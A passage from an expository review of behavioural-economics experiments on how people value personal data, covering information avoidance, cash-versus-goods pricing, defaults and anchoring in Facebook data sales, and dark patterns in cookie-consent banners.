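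Shoppers who chose the anonymous card often wrote that they did not want to give their name or "be linked", and only one mentioned safety. These reasons suggest an intrinsic taste for privacy, which Lin separated from expected financial loss, more than a calculation of harm. Lin estimated the average intrinsic value of a single demographic detail at between $0.14 and $2.37, depending on the detail. If people value the privacy of their purchases at similar amounts, many will be nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing $2, and a change in framing can then reverse many decisions.

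Loss aversion, entitlement and uncertainty would each make people tend to keep the card they start with, so the gift card results cannot show how much each contributes.

### When people can avoid seeing the trade-off

In the gift card experiment, every shopper read what each card meant for her privacy. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, tested what happens when people can avoid reading such information. He recruited workers on Mechanical Turk for a survey about their health and finances. They could answer anonymously for a 2-cent bonus or log in with Facebook for a 52-cent bonus. Logging in gave him their name, profile picture, gender and email address.

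In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2019), 64% of the participants who saw this trade-off on the screen stayed anonymous. Other participants saw the two bonuses, but the column with the privacy settings was hidden. They knew there was an even chance that the larger bonus required the Facebook login. If it didn't, they could take the extra money and stay anonymous. They could reveal the column instantly and for free with one click, but 58% did not. Among participants who started with the column hidden and whose larger bonus required the login, only 40% stayed anonymous.

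People who would sell their profile for 50 cents have no reason to click, because they will take the larger bonus whatever the column contains. About 36% of participants fell into this group, judging by the choices people made when they could see the trade-off. Since 58% did not look, roughly another 22% passed up free information that would have been useful to them.

Svirsky calls this *information avoidance*. He adapted the design from an experiment on altruism, in which people could avoid learning whether taking more money for themselves would leave a stranger with less. He argues that people give up privacy more readily if they do not have to face the fact that they are doing so.

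Some people may also have failed to click because they were rushed or confused. To check this, Svirsky ran a version in which the hidden column contained a second sum of money instead of a privacy setting. In that version 66% clicked, compared with 42% when it contained the privacy setting. Something about privacy therefore discouraged people from looking. But a third of participants didn't click even to see the money, so ordinary inattention probably explains much of the failure to click.

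Research on information avoidance outside privacy offers a similar warning. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2022) reports an experiment with 6,421 people that separated the wish to protect one's image from other reasons for avoiding information. Image concerns mattered, but less than half as much as the usual method of measuring them would suggest.

Svirsky's 2018 draft also describes a group who answered a multiple price list with offers from 50 cents to $5. About 31% would log in for 50 cents, while 42% refused even $5, roughly an hour's pay on Mechanical Turk. Only 27% fell in between, so an average price would describe few of these people. An early version of the gift card paper by Acquisti and colleagues also reports that privacy valuations were not normally distributed.

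Svirsky concludes that even people who would give up nearly an hour's wages for privacy will part with it for small sums if they can avoid seeing the consequences. His percentages do not establish this, because different people took part in each version. When the column was hidden, 40% stayed anonymous, about the same share as the 42% who refused $5. Hiding the column may therefore have swayed mainly people who would have refused 50 cents but accepted a few dollars.

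Svirsky happened to run one round of the experiment shortly before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018. The press reported that the political consultancy had collected the data of almost 90 million Facebook users, most of it without their consent. The firm had gathered much of this data by paying workers on Mechanical Turk to share their profiles. Svirsky repeated the experiment 11 days after the story broke and again about six weeks later. When participants could see the trade-off, about two thirds chose privacy in every round. When they had to click to see it, the share who kept their profiles private rose from 40% in the first round to 58% in the second, then fell to 46% in the third.

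The news seems to have made people more willing to look without changing what they chose after looking. Each round had new participants, though, so differences between the samples could also have contributed.

Svirsky's results make him pessimistic about privacy laws that rely on informing people. In his experiment, the entire disclosure was two words, "high privacy" or "low privacy", and most people still did not open it. But participants did use this information when they could not miss it. The results are a reason to doubt that disclosures work when people have to click to see them, and they give some support to putting the consequences next to the choice.

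### Data for cash and data for goods

Most online services give users search results, videos or social networking in exchange for their data, instead of cash. Geoff Tomaino, Klaus Wertenbroch and Daniel Walters ran 11 experiments to test whether the form of payment changes the price people put on their data. They summarize the experiments in INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*. In a typical task, participants stated how much cash they would want for three hours of their location data. They also chose from goods such as e-books, film rentals and months of Netflix, and stated how many units they would want for the same data. Finally, they stated how much cash they would take in place of those goods.

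The last question converts the data's value in goods into money. Participants valued the whole bundle, which addresses the objection that a twelfth e-book is worth less than the first. They consistently valued their data more highly when they priced it directly in cash than when they valued it in goods.

An example in Kaye's *How do consumers value their data?* shows why these answers conflict. A woman wants at least $57 in cash or 12 e-books for her data, and she values 12 e-books at $37. She would refuse $45 for the data, but she would trade it for the 12 e-books and then trade the e-books for $45. She would then have sold her data for $45, the price she refused.

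Economists call such preferences *intransitive* because they form a circle and cannot be ranked from best to worst. Loss aversion does not explain the circle, since she gives up the same data whether she receives cash or books.

Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters attribute the gap to uncertainty about what data is worth. They argue that thinking in cash makes people concentrate more on its value. When they asked Mechanical Turk workers to price their labour, which has a familiar wage, the cash and goods prices matched. The gap for location data also disappeared when they told participants that the market price was $51.50. However, the stated price may have moved both prices towards the same number without making anyone surer of what the data was worth to them.

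The researchers suggest that companies may be paying too little for data because they pay in services. This follows only if the price people ask in cash is the right one. That price could be too high if people ask for more because selling data for money feels improper.

Asking for prices may cause some of the inconsistency. *Revealed Privacy Preferences* reports an experiment in which people first traded off sharing one kind of personal information against sharing another, with no money involved. The choices of 63% fit a stable ranking of the options, about the same share as in other areas of decision-making. Participants then put prices on sharing the information, and only a third were consistent in both tasks. Participants' choices also correlated with their everyday privacy behaviour, which suggests that many people have real preferences about their data that they cannot reliably express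 in dollars.

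## Facebook data for sale: defaults combined with price ranges

Acquisti and colleagues offered every shopper the same $2, so their gift card experiment could not show how shoppers would have responded to other amounts. In a study published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, Lin and Strulov-Shlain let people name a price for their Facebook data while varying both the default and the range of prices shown. They report that an opt-out default lowered valuations by 22% compared with an opt-in default, and that a price list from $0 to $50 lowered them by 37% compared with one from $50 to $100. Both figures are slightly larger than the underlying estimates and depend on how the analysis treats people who asked for very high prices or refused to sell.

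### Five kinds of data and six versions of the form

Lin and Strulov-Shlain recruited American Facebook users aged 18 to 64, 2,010 through advertisements on Facebook and 3,018 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant put a price on five things, in random order: their "about me" page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and the answers they had just given to the researchers' survey.

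For each item, participants worked through the price list and then typed an exact figure, with a 2% chance of a real exchange. The default applied to every price on the list, and each participant's default and price list stayed the same for all five items.

Only the price a participant typed decided whether a sale went ahead. Participants who left every preselected "yes" unchanged still had to type a price afterwards, so the default could affect sales only by influencing that price. This is a harder test of a default's effect than a single checkbox, where doing nothing counts as an answer.

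The table shows the average valuations implied by the researchers' regression, across all five kinds of data. The regression treats any answer above $100 as "at least $100" and assumes the default has the same dollar effect with either list.

| Price list | Opt-out default | Active choice | Opt-in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0–50 | $48 | $50 | $53 |
| $50–100 | $64 | $66 | $69 |

The low list reduced valuations by about $16, and the opt-out default reduced them by about $5 compared with the opt-in default. Active choice produced valuations roughly halfway between those of the two defaults. In the 2002 survey experiment, by contrast, active choice produced almost the same answers as the opt-out default.

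### From dollars to percentages

According to the table, the low list lowered valuations by about a quarter and the opt-out default by less than a tenth. The headline percentages come from a second regression, which uses the logarithm of each valuation and includes answers of up to $1,000 as given. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $10 to $20 counts as much as a rise from $100 to $200, because both are doublings.

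In this regression, the coefficient is −0.374 for the low list and 0.221 for the opt-in default compared with the opt-out default. Lin and Strulov-Shlain read these directly as 37% and 22%. That works well for very small coefficients, but larger ones need converting. Since e^−0.374 is about 0.69, the low list reduced valuations by about 31%. Since e^0.221 is about 1.25, valuations were about 25% higher under the opt-in default than under the opt-out default, which is the same as 20% lower under opt-out than under opt-in (1/1.25 = 0.80).

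The treatment of extreme answers makes a bigger difference. In 18.3% of cases, participants said they would not share the item at any price. A refusal has no dollar value, so the researchers replaced refusals and very high valuations with a cut-off value. They also repeated the analysis with lower cut-offs. The table converts their coefficients into percentages.

| Cut-off | Low list compared with high list | Opt-out compared with opt-in default |
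|---|---|---|
| $100 | 42% lower | 10% lower |
| $250 | 37% lower | 16% lower |
| $500 | 34% lower | 18% lower |
| $1,000 | 31% lower | 20% lower |

The price-list effect shrinks as the cut-off rises because the low list produced more refusals. Participants refused to sell at any price in 21.2% of cases with the low list and in 15.5% with the high one. Raising the cut-off from $100 to $1,000 adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the log valuation of each refusal. The extra 5.7 percentage points of refusals therefore raise the low-list average by about 0.13 (0.057 × 2.3) relative to the high-list average. The coefficient moved by 0.17, from −0.540 to −0.374, so the extra refusals account for most of the change.

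The default effect grows instead, and about half of the headline figure depends on answers above $100. Participants had no financial reason to be accurate above that amount, because the computer never offered more than $95. They had better incentives to be accurate in the answers behind the 10% figure, but that figure ignores any real differences among people who value their data at more than $100. At the $100 cut-off, the log regression shows no statistically significant difference between active choice and the opt-out default.

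The abstract of a 2023 draft by Lin and Strulov-Shlain reported effects of 14–22% for the default and 37–53% for the price list. The published abstract gives only the highest figure for the default (22%) and the lowest for the price list (37%), which makes the two effects look closer in size than they appear at most of the cut-offs.

### Why the cheaper list produced more refusals

The extra refusals mean that the low list did not lower everyone's asking price. At most prices, more people were willing to sell after seeing the low list than the high one. But the two data supply curves cross at about $95, and above that price the high list would bring in more sellers.

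Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest two reasons. Low offers may have annoyed some people into refusing altogether. Or people whose price was far above the top of the list may have ticked "I do not want to share my data at any price" as a shortcut, rather than work out that price.

The form's design is another possible explanation. The option to refuse at any price appeared only after a participant had turned down every price on the list. For example, a woman who would sell her posts for $70 would turn down every price on the $0–50 list and then see the option. With the $50–100 list, she would accept $70 and never see it. Many more people therefore saw the option with the low list, including some who would otherwise have named a price. Researchers could test whether low offers cause a backlash by showing everyone the option.

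### Anchoring or a confusing list?

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. It is a natural explanation for the $16 gap, but the gap could also have arisen because participants misunderstood the form.

The highest price on the low list and the lowest price on the high list are both $50. Suppose a man who values his likes at $20 gets the high list. He accepts every price on it, and if he assumes his answer has to be on the list, he types $50. Another man, who values his likes at $80, gets the low list, rejects every price and types $50 for the same reason. The first mistake raises the average for the high list and the second lowers the average for the low list, though neither man has changed his mind about what his likes are worth.

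The results contain signs of this. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that valuations bunched near the ends of each list, and that the supply curves were furthest apart in the middle of the price range. But only 3% of participants gave an endpoint for all five items, and 93% consistently typed figures that agreed with their answers on the list. These figures don't rule out the misunderstanding, because people can misread the form some of the time, and someone who accepts every price from $50 upwards and then types $50 has given matching answers even if he misunderstood the form.

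Participants had practised typing prices outside their list by selling imaginary gift cards. When the researchers controlled for how far each person's practice price was from the card's value, the price-list effect fell from $16 to $5, and it disappeared in the log regression. The card's value was stated on the screen, so people who mispriced it had probably misunderstood the task. The adjustment therefore suggests that confusion accounts for a large part of the effect.

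Adjusting for the practice answers may also hide part of the list's real effect. Participants practised with the same kind of list they would see later, so it may already have influenced those answers. The default effect also fell after the adjustment, from $5.2 to $3.0.

General research on anchoring gives some reason to expect a real effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that pooled 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect. Numbers that people saw only incidentally had a weaker effect or none. Anchors also seem to affect prices less than other judgments. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

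Participants have to respond to every line of a price list, so the prices are not incidental numbers. They may also seem informative. Someone asked to sell her posts could reasonably guess that a buyer who lists prices from $50 to $100 expects to pay about that much, even after reading that the computer draws its offer separately. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that less informative anchors had weaker effects, while incentives for accuracy made little or no difference. Raising the 2% chance of a real exchange might therefore do little to reduce anchoring, though it might make people read the instructions more carefully.

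Companies can use the same technique without a list. Datacy, a marketplace for personal data, shows users an estimate of what their data is worth beside the button for selling it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that such an estimate could change people's asking prices, but not of how much, because a single estimate, unlike a price range, has no endpoints for people to misread.

### Arbitrary levels and stable rankings

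If a list of prices can change how much people ask for their data, their valuations might be entirely arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) proposed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that prices are partly arbitrary but still look orderly.

Researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more. Those with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball.

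Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. A student might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an average wine. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25, an irrelevant number can influence her answer. Once she says yes, she uses that answer as a precedent, reasoning that a rare wine must be worth more than $25 because she just agreed to pay that much for an average one. Her later answers are consistent enough for an economist to draw a demand curve from them, but a different first question would have shifted the whole curve up or down.

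The size of the original effect is in doubt. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who repeated the manipulation with common goods and found "very weak anchoring effects".

In the Facebook experiment, the ranking of the five kinds of data by asking price stayed the same. Participants asked the most for friends and followers, then for posts, the "about me" page, likes and survey answers. On average, they asked about $29 more for friends and followers than for survey answers.

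Ariely and colleagues predict that a person's later answers will be consistent with the first, so a ranking within one person's answers is not enough to refute them. Lin and Strulov-Shlain therefore looked only at the first item each participant priced. Because the order was random, they could compare people who priced posts first with people who priced likes first, none of whom had an earlier answer to be consistent with. The differences between the kinds of data were about as large as before. The researchers also randomly varied how much history they requested, from one month of posts and likes to everything since the person had joined Facebook, and people asked for more money when the history was longer.

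These tests show that people have some idea of what their data is worth before they give their first answer, but not that the dollar amounts are right. Ariely and colleagues accept that first valuations can reflect real differences as well as irrelevant ones, and the Facebook results fit this. Valuations of friends lists and posts differed by $9, while switching price lists moved valuations by $16. A regulator could learn from such answers that people consider friends lists more sensitive than likes, but would have much less reason to trust the dollar figure for either.

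### Telling people what data is worth

A price list is at most a hint about what data is worth, but Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) gave people an actual figure in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*. They asked 4,149 Americans for the lowest payment they would take for all their Facebook data, including photos and private messages, under a selling rule that rewarded honest answers. The median answer was $750.

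Each participant then read either that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over the next three years or that each user affected by a 2020 data settlement had received $400. Both statements were true. Everyone could then change their price, and 28.6% did. Among those who had first asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price, and 98% of those changes were increases. People who had asked for more than $400 hardly changed their prices. The share asking for at least $400 rose from 60.9% to 70.1%.

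Collis and colleagues argue that simple anchoring cannot explain this pattern, since an anchor should pull high valuations down as well as low ones up. They also checked whether people revised their answers just because they were invited to. In a separate group of 251 people who received no information, only six revised their answers.

The one-sided response fits a concern with fairness. A seller who learns that Facebook earns $400 from her data still loses the same amount by sharing it, but a $100 payment may now feel like a bad deal. Someone who wants $5,000 because the data includes her private messages has no such reason to lower her price. The two statements also seem to have influenced people in different ways. Those who read about Facebook's revenue more often explained their answers by what the data was worth, while those who read about the settlement more often stressed how sensitive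 it was.

The kind of information people receive also affects how they value their data. In the data broker experiment by Collis, Sen and Wu, learning how exposed their data already was tended to lower people's valuations.

The one-sided result also makes the effect of the Facebook price lists harder to interpret. Lin and Strulov-Shlain had no group without a list, so they cannot tell whether the low list pulled valuations down or the high list pushed them up. If people respond mainly to figures above their own, the high list caused most of the difference, and "37% decrease" describes the effect in the wrong direction. A second experiment by Ariely and colleagues did include a group that saw no figure. They asked 132 people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those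 who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. People who had seen no figure asked for about 44 cents, much closer to the 10-cent group.

### Who is moved

Lin and Strulov-Shlain also wanted to know which people the two frames affected most. Because each person saw only one version of the form, the researchers used a *causal forest*. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits participants by traits such as age and income, and estimates a frame's effect among people with similar traits.

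People who were predicted to ask for little money for their data also tended to have a larger predicted response to the price list. The correlation between the average valuation and the price-list effect was −0.46, while its correlation with the default effect was practically zero (−0.04).

Part of the first correlation may come from measuring valuations in logs, since a $10 shift is half of a $20 valuation but only a tenth of a $100 one. Someone who wants $500 for her posts also turns down every price on both lists, so switching lists gives her little reason to change her answer. The default effect, however, seems to have been about the same percentage for people with high and low valuations.

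Younger, poorer and less educated participants, and those who clicked on more Facebook ads, responded more strongly to the frames. These groups also valued their data less on average. Lin and Strulov-Shlain note that Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) had also found stronger effects of choice architecture among people of lower socioeconomic status. In a wage experiment, *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) also found that an anchor had more influence on the pay demanded by people with less education and less work experience.

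These differences between groups are a poor guide to any one person. Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 anchored estimates to reach the conclusion in their paper's title, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*. A test for identifying easily influenced individuals would be hard to trust, even if a difference between income groups is real.

In both Facebook experiments, people with lower incomes asked for less. The results for gender differed: women asked for more than men in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's study, but for less in that of Collis and colleagues, where the medians were $558 for women and $1,000 for men. In the latter study, Black participants had a median of $500 and white participants $1,000. Reading the $400 figure narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them. Women, Black participants and people with lower incomes were more likely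 to revise their valuations after reading it.

If poorer people ask for less money for their data and are influenced more by a list of low prices, a company that uses such a list will save the most money on them. A company that pays everyone the same amount will instead affect whose data it gets.

### When more data means a worse sample

Companies that sell consent software promote the share of users who agree as the measure of success. Lin and Strulov-Shlain argue that this measure neglects *representativeness*, or how closely the people who share data resemble the population a company wants to learn about. They cite large but unrepresentative surveys that overestimated US COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 14 to 17 percentage points.

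In a hypothetical population of 100 people with lower incomes and 100 with higher incomes, valuations under the opt-in default and the high price list are spread evenly from $0 to $100 in the lower-income group and from $0 to $200 in the higher-income group. Switching to the opt-out default and the low price list halves every valuation in the lower-income group, so the range becomes $0 to $50. The same switch cuts every valuation in the higher-income group by only a fifth, so that range becomes $0 to $160.

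| Offer | Frame | Lower-income people who share | Higher-income people who share | Total | Lower-income share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Opt-in, high list | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| $40 | Opt-out, low list | 80 | 25 | 105 | 76% |
| $120 | Opt-in, high list | 100 | 60 | 160 | 63% |
| $120 | Opt-out, low list | 100 | 75 | 175 | 57% |

A representative sample would be half lower-income. At an offer of $40, the opt-out default and low list add 45 people, but 40 of them come from the group that was already overrepresented, so the larger sample is less representative. At $120, everyone with a lower income shares whichever form they see. The 15 people added by the opt-out default and low list all have higher incomes, so the larger sample is more representative.

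Lin and Strulov-Shlain used their participants' valuations to simulate the same comparison at every offer from $25 to $90. The opt-out default with the low list always collected the most data. At low prices, another of the six versions often gave a considerably more representative sample, but at higher prices the opt-out default with the low list was more often the most representative too. They infer that the trade-off between collecting more data and getting a representative sample matters most to new and small companies, which have data from few people.

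Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured the conflict between collecting more data and reducing bias by comparing two frames at each price, the one that collected the most data and the one with the least bias. Bias is the average difference between the people who shared and all participants, on an index of traits such as age, income and education. Moving to the least biased frame reduced bias by a median of 4.76% for every 1% of data given up. This ratio was about 60% higher when the company could show different frames to different kinds of people. The 2023 draft reported the two changes separately, with an average of 46.5% less bias for 7.7% less data.

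Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the company does with the data. Let r be the number of times more a 1% change in volume matters to the data's value than a 1% change in bias. If payments did not come into it, the company should switch whenever r is below 4.76. But collecting less data also means paying fewer people, which makes the switch more attractive. For a company that has already chosen its most profitable price, Lin and Strulov-Shlain derive the condition

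r × (1 − 0.78) − 1.38 < 4.76.

A 1% higher price increases volume by 0.78% and decreases bias by 1.38%. These figures measure how well paying more substitutes for a better frame. The condition holds when r is below about 28, so by this estimate the company should switch unless volume matters at least 28 times as much as bias. Equivalently, it should switch if it would rather have 10% less bias than 0.36% more data.

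One reason for caution about this result is that the least biased frame at each price is the best of six samples, and some samples will look representative by luck. This problem is worst when few people share, which is also when the simulated gains are largest. Another reason is that a percentage reduction in bias doesn't show how serious the bias was to begin with.

A company can sometimes correct the imbalance afterwards by *reweighting*, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Lin and Strulov-Shlain point out that this reduces the effective sample size. In the invented example, though, the larger sample is still more precise after reweighting. When each income group gets equal weight, the 105 people who share at $40 give an average as precise as a balanced sample of 76 would, while the 60 who share under the other frame match a balanced sample of only 53.

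This holds whenever a frame brings in more people from every group, because each group's average then becomes more precise. It assumes that the company knows the makeup of the population it cares about, and that within each group the people who share resemble those who don't. The conflict between volume and representativeness is therefore strongest when the company doesn't know this makeup, or when willingness to share is correlated with traits it can't see. Such a correlation is plausible in many data sets built from volunteers, including the conversations that people let AI companies use for training.

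### How far the results travel

The Facebook experiment covers a narrow part of ordinary data collection because most websites don't offer cash. Experiments by Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters suggest that people value their data differently when they are paid with a service. Lin and Strulov-Shlain also point out that companies change their designs when a law bans the old ones, so estimates for any one frame can soon be out of date.

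They also do not expect the people who value their data least to be the most susceptible to frames in every setting. They see no strong theoretical reason for this pattern, and people's preferences change with the purpose of the data. Without the pattern, the frame that collects the most data does not necessarily make the sample less representative.

About 64% of participants had a bachelor's degree, compared with 33% of American adults, and only about 2,000 of the 158,000 people who saw the Facebook advertisement completed the study. Participants recruited on Facebook valued their data more highly than those from Prolific, a paid survey panel, and responded less to the frames. Many privacy experiments rely on such panels, so they may overstate how much framing affects the wider public.

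In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) later grouped the Facebook study with experiments conducted in laboratories or artificial settings, and turned to the cookie banners people see while browsing the web.

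## Cookie banners: hidden options, button order and closing the window

A *cookie* is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a visitor logged in or save the contents of a shopping basket, while others let advertising companies recognize the same browser on many sites. A *cookie banner* is the box that asks for permission to use cookies. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 60% of popular European websites displayed one after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018.

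Lin and Strulov-Shlain offered Facebook users money and asked them to think about a price. Cookie banners involve no payment and appear when people are trying to read something else.

### Early evidence from Europe

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The cookie notice's position, the choices it offered and its wording all affected consent. The GDPR's principles include protecting data by default and asking about each purpose separately. The researchers estimated that if websites followed both, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the one running the website.

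That figure applies to a banner on which tracking is off unless visitors turn it on. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, reports that people accept cookies significantly more often when a banner has only a confirmation button or a yes/no choice than when it offers more detailed choices.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites that used off-the-shelf banner software. Only 11.8% met the minimal requirements that the researchers derived from European law. The rest relied on implied consent or on *dark patterns*, interfaces that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

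The same researchers tested eight common designs on 40 people, using a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into the sites they normally visited. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed controls on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat at its edge. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 40 participants. A larger American study later adopted the extension method.

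### Six banners and a week of browsing

Lin and the economists Chiara Farronato and Andrey Fradkin reported that study in *Designing Consent*. They recruited American adults through Prolific in early 2024 and paid them $7.50 to install a Chrome extension called Cookie Manager. Of the 1,227 people who started, 563 provided usable data.

Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, from Facebook and Amazon to little-known shops. They then browsed as usual for a week, and the extension showed them a banner on about 42% of the sites they visited. It chose one of six designs at random for each person on each new site. Each person therefore saw different designs, which let the researchers separate the effect of a design from each person's habits.

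The neutral banner listed "cookie settings", "accept all" and "reject all", in that order and in the same colour. The other five banners hid an option, changed the order or used colour for emphasis. Hidden options were behind the "cookie settings" button, so choosing them took extra clicks. Farronato and colleagues call this *deliberate obstruction*. Every banner also had an X in the corner that let users close it without making a choice.

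When someone chose an option, the extension looked for the website's own banner and tried to click the matching button. The researchers therefore describe the choices as incentive-compatible. But according to the study's registration, *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition* (Fradkin, 2024), the extension did nothing with the answer if a site had no banner of its own. Many American sites have none, so some choices had no consequences. The researchers told participants only that the extension would "try to pass on" their choices.

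### Hidden buttons and prominent ones

The first row of the table shows the share of people who took each action with the neutral banner. The other rows show how much each design changed those shares, in percentage points. A dagger marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Banner | Accept, assigned sites | Reject, assigned sites | Close, assigned sites | Accept, ordinary browsing | Reject, ordinary browsing | Close, ordinary browsing |
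|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% | 24% | 8% | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | +8.3 | −17.8 | +3.9 | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9† |
| "Accept" hidden | −46.4 | +19.3 | +23.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | +2.0† | −0.7† | −1.0† | +3.8 | −0.1† | −4.1 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.3† | +1.4† | −1.2 | +0.4† | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" on top, others grey | +3.5 | −1.7† | −1.2† | +3.1 | −1.6† | −2.0 |

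Hiding an option had by far the largest effects. Whether the hidden option was "accept" or "reject", between two thirds and three quarters of the people who would have chosen it no longer did, though it was still available behind the settings button. Hiding "accept" changed more people's choices in total, mainly because more people wanted to accept in the first place.

The order and colour of the buttons changed the share of people who accepted or rejected by less than 4 percentage points. In ordinary browsing, putting "accept" on top had about the same effect with or without grey buttons, so the grey itself did little. Utz and colleagues list nudging among the factors that substantially affect consent, whereas Farronato and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that visual emphasis has a minimal effect. The two descriptions are compatible because "nudging" can also include pre-ticked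 boxes.

The table slightly misstates the effect of hiding "reject", because the banner that hid it also moved "accept" to the top. The researchers had registered a banner with "accept" on top as the baseline, but they disclose that they later switched to the one with "settings" on top. An appendix to the January 2026 version separates the two changes. In ordinary browsing, hiding "reject" alone reduced rejections by 9.3 percentage points but raised acceptances by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. The share of people closing the window rose by 6.0 points, and the share accepting only some kinds of cookies rose by 1.6.

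When people browsing normally couldn't see a "reject" button, most of those who would have refused closed the window instead, and few agreed. A website therefore gains little from hiding the button unless it also treats closing the window as permission.

### What happens when people close the banner

If a visitor closes a cookie banner by clicking the X, most American websites collect all cookies, so the banner has an opt-out default even when no box is ticked.

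The share of visitors a site can track depends on whether closing the banner counts as acceptance or refusal. When people saw the neutral banner in ordinary browsing, 61% accepted and 22% closed the window. Given those same choices, the site can track 83% of its visitors if closing means acceptance, but can fully track only 61% if it means refusal. Under the usual American default, which treats closing as acceptance, even the banner that hid "accept" would let a site track about 70% of visitors, because roughly half of them closed it.

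This comparison assumes that people would behave the same way under a different default, because Farronato and colleagues did not randomize the default. People might close fewer banners if they knew what closing them did, but most did not know. In a survey at the end of the study, 52.2% said that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, and 21.7% said it meant accepting them. Others were unsure, and about 14% never answered. Among those who did answer, about three in five wrongly thought that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies.

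Cookie banners differ from most of the defaults in earlier experiments because people may close a banner believing they have refused. People can follow a default as a recommendation, or use it as a reference point, only if they know what it is, so neither explanation fits someone who makes this mistake. Effort, inattention and misunderstanding are better explanations, and none of them makes closing the window good evidence that someone wants to share their data.

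People closed 22% of banners in ordinary browsing and 8% on the assigned sites, presumably because they had other things to do when browsing on their own. When the researchers counted each closed window according to what people believed closing it did, the results were almost the same in both settings. An estimated 63% of people on the assigned sites and 62% in ordinary browsing intended to accept, and 30% in both intended to reject. The results from the assigned sites therefore reflected what people wanted fairly well, but underestimated how often the default would apply because people closed the banner.

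Closing also became more common as the week went on, by nearly two percentage points a day. The researchers favour the explanation that participants lost interest in the study, though banner fatigue could also account for the rise. They tested fatigue directly by showing some people a banner at most once every 10 minutes and others at most once every 60. The two groups made similar choices. However, the first group saw banners on 53% of sites and the second on 30%, so the test is weak evidence about people who see a banner on every site for years.

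### Which people and which websites

Some people accepted nearly everything and others refused nearly everything. Choices varied much more between people than between websites, with a standard deviation more than five times as large after adjusting for other factors. Women accepted somewhat less often than men. People who said they valued privacy highly rejected cookies only 7 points more often than others.

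Participants' choices also depended on the website. They were 3 percentage points more likely to accept on sites they had heard of, and a further 7 points more likely on sites they normally visited. They accepted less often on adult, political and government sites. In the October 2025 draft, 30.8% of participants varied their choices between sites when the banner design stayed the same, compared with 68.9% when it changed. Part of that difference is probably because each person saw the neutral banner on only about a sixth of the sites, which gave them fewer chances to vary their choices under a constant design.

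Farronato and colleagues found no evidence that dark patterns help large companies more than small ones. Popular sites got more consent, but hiding or moving a button had about the same effect on popular and obscure sites. Banning such designs would therefore probably not reduce the advantage that well-known companies have in collecting data.

The economist Ginger Jin discussed the paper at a US Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. In her slides, Jin (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the market could correct the problem by itself. Consumers rarely see what a site does with their data after they choose, so they may never learn that a banner misled them. Competition could also worsen the problem if it makes data more valuable to each site.

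She also argues that websites use the tactic that works. Her slides list obstruction on 78.5% of banners, a figure the October 2025 draft takes from Utz and colleagues. The slides also list 3.8% for reordering and under 2% for highlighting, but these appear to be the same draft's figures for the effects on acceptance, copied into the wrong row. Highlighting is common. *SoK* reports that many providers of banner software use it in their standard design. Websites evidently use weak tactics as well as strong ones, perhaps because changing a colour is easy.

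### What the banners cost in time

Cookie banners take up people's time even when they end up with the choice they wanted. In ordinary browsing, participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with the neutral banner, and they visited about 53 different websites a week. If every site showed a banner, dealing with them would take about six and a half minutes a week, worth about $4 at the average American wage of $36 an hour.

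Clicking "settings" added only about four seconds, but most people gave up the hidden option to avoid it. Either they strongly dislike extra clicks or they do not care much about any single banner.

The $4 estimate depends on a few heavy users and on how often sites ask. The median participant visited only 38 sites during the study week, which would cost about $2.80. The calculation also assumes that every site asks again each week. Sites that save an earlier answer don't need to ask again, so someone who returns to the same few sites would lose less time.

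### From clicks to dollars

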